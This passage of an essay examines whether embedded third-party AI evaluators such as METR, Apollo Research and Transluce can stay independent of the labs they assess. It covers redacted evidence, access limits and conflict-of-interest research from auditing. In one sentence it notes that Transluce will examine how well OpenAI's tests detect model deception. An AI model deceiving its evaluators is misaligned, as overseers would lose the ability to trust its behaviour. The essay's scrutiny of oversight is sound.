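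Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from exceptions it notes, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When a company removes the key evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have to trust Ruth's.

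OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, without payment, examining how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce also plans to publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

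Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

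NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks evaluators need to talk to employees because they "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

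If Ruth worked at OpenAI and wanted to report a skipped test, she could hardly do it discreetly under these rules unless she was already on the list.

### Whether evaluators become loyal too

Some evaluators had friends at the labs before they began evaluating them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Gyges also notes that METR accepts free use of AI models from labs, has received money indirectly from Coefficient Giving, and has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time.

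Gyges goes further and accuses Amodei of a malicious lie, but these facts don't establish that. METR has published its ties, and says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain. But Cain's experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem.

Professional training doesn't prevent this kind of bias either. In 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Some were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 per cent more likely to approve its accounts, though they had never met anyone who worked there.

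Repeated contact may add to the problem. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands, and reported in 2016 that inspectors found fewer violations at factories they had inspected before. A review after the 2008 financial crisis found that staff placed inside large banks by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had often deferred to those banks. One person told the reviewers they had seen this begin within their first three weeks on the job. If that is typical, Transluce's six weeks are long enough for deference to develop.

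If evaluators made only short visits and had limited contact with staff, they would have less time to make friends but would also learn less. The evidence from factories suggests replacing the evaluators without reducing access. METR could send different staff to Anthropic each year. It could also have the people on site collect the evidence while colleagues who have never met Anthropic's employees decide what it shows, though Anthropic would have to let the evidence be taken off site.

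Who chooses the evaluators also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

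AI labs still choose their evaluators, and outsiders cannot repeat the work if the evidence stays secret. The labs do not pay METR or Transluce, which removes one pressure that the Gujarat auditors faced. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Evaluators may also want to work at the labs. Balesni helped found Apollo in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, one of the areas Apollo now assesses. OpenAI's rules include a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which are usually waits before someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

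Ruth's sense of purpose as an employee depends partly on her lab doing good, whereas an evaluator who finds that a lab is dangerous has done her job, and many people in the AI safety community will admire her for it. METR's November report prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR, so eleven weeks at Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing something alarming. The report is weaker evidence that METR would criticise Anthropic's conduct, because a finding that a company is improving its models unusually fast can also impress its investors.

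An evaluator's mission gives her a stake in a different belief, that evaluation from the inside makes labs safer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. An evaluator who concluded that this had happened would have to consider leaving, which would end her access and influence. She could easily decide to stay and ask for better terms next year, for much the same reasons Ruth stays at her lab.
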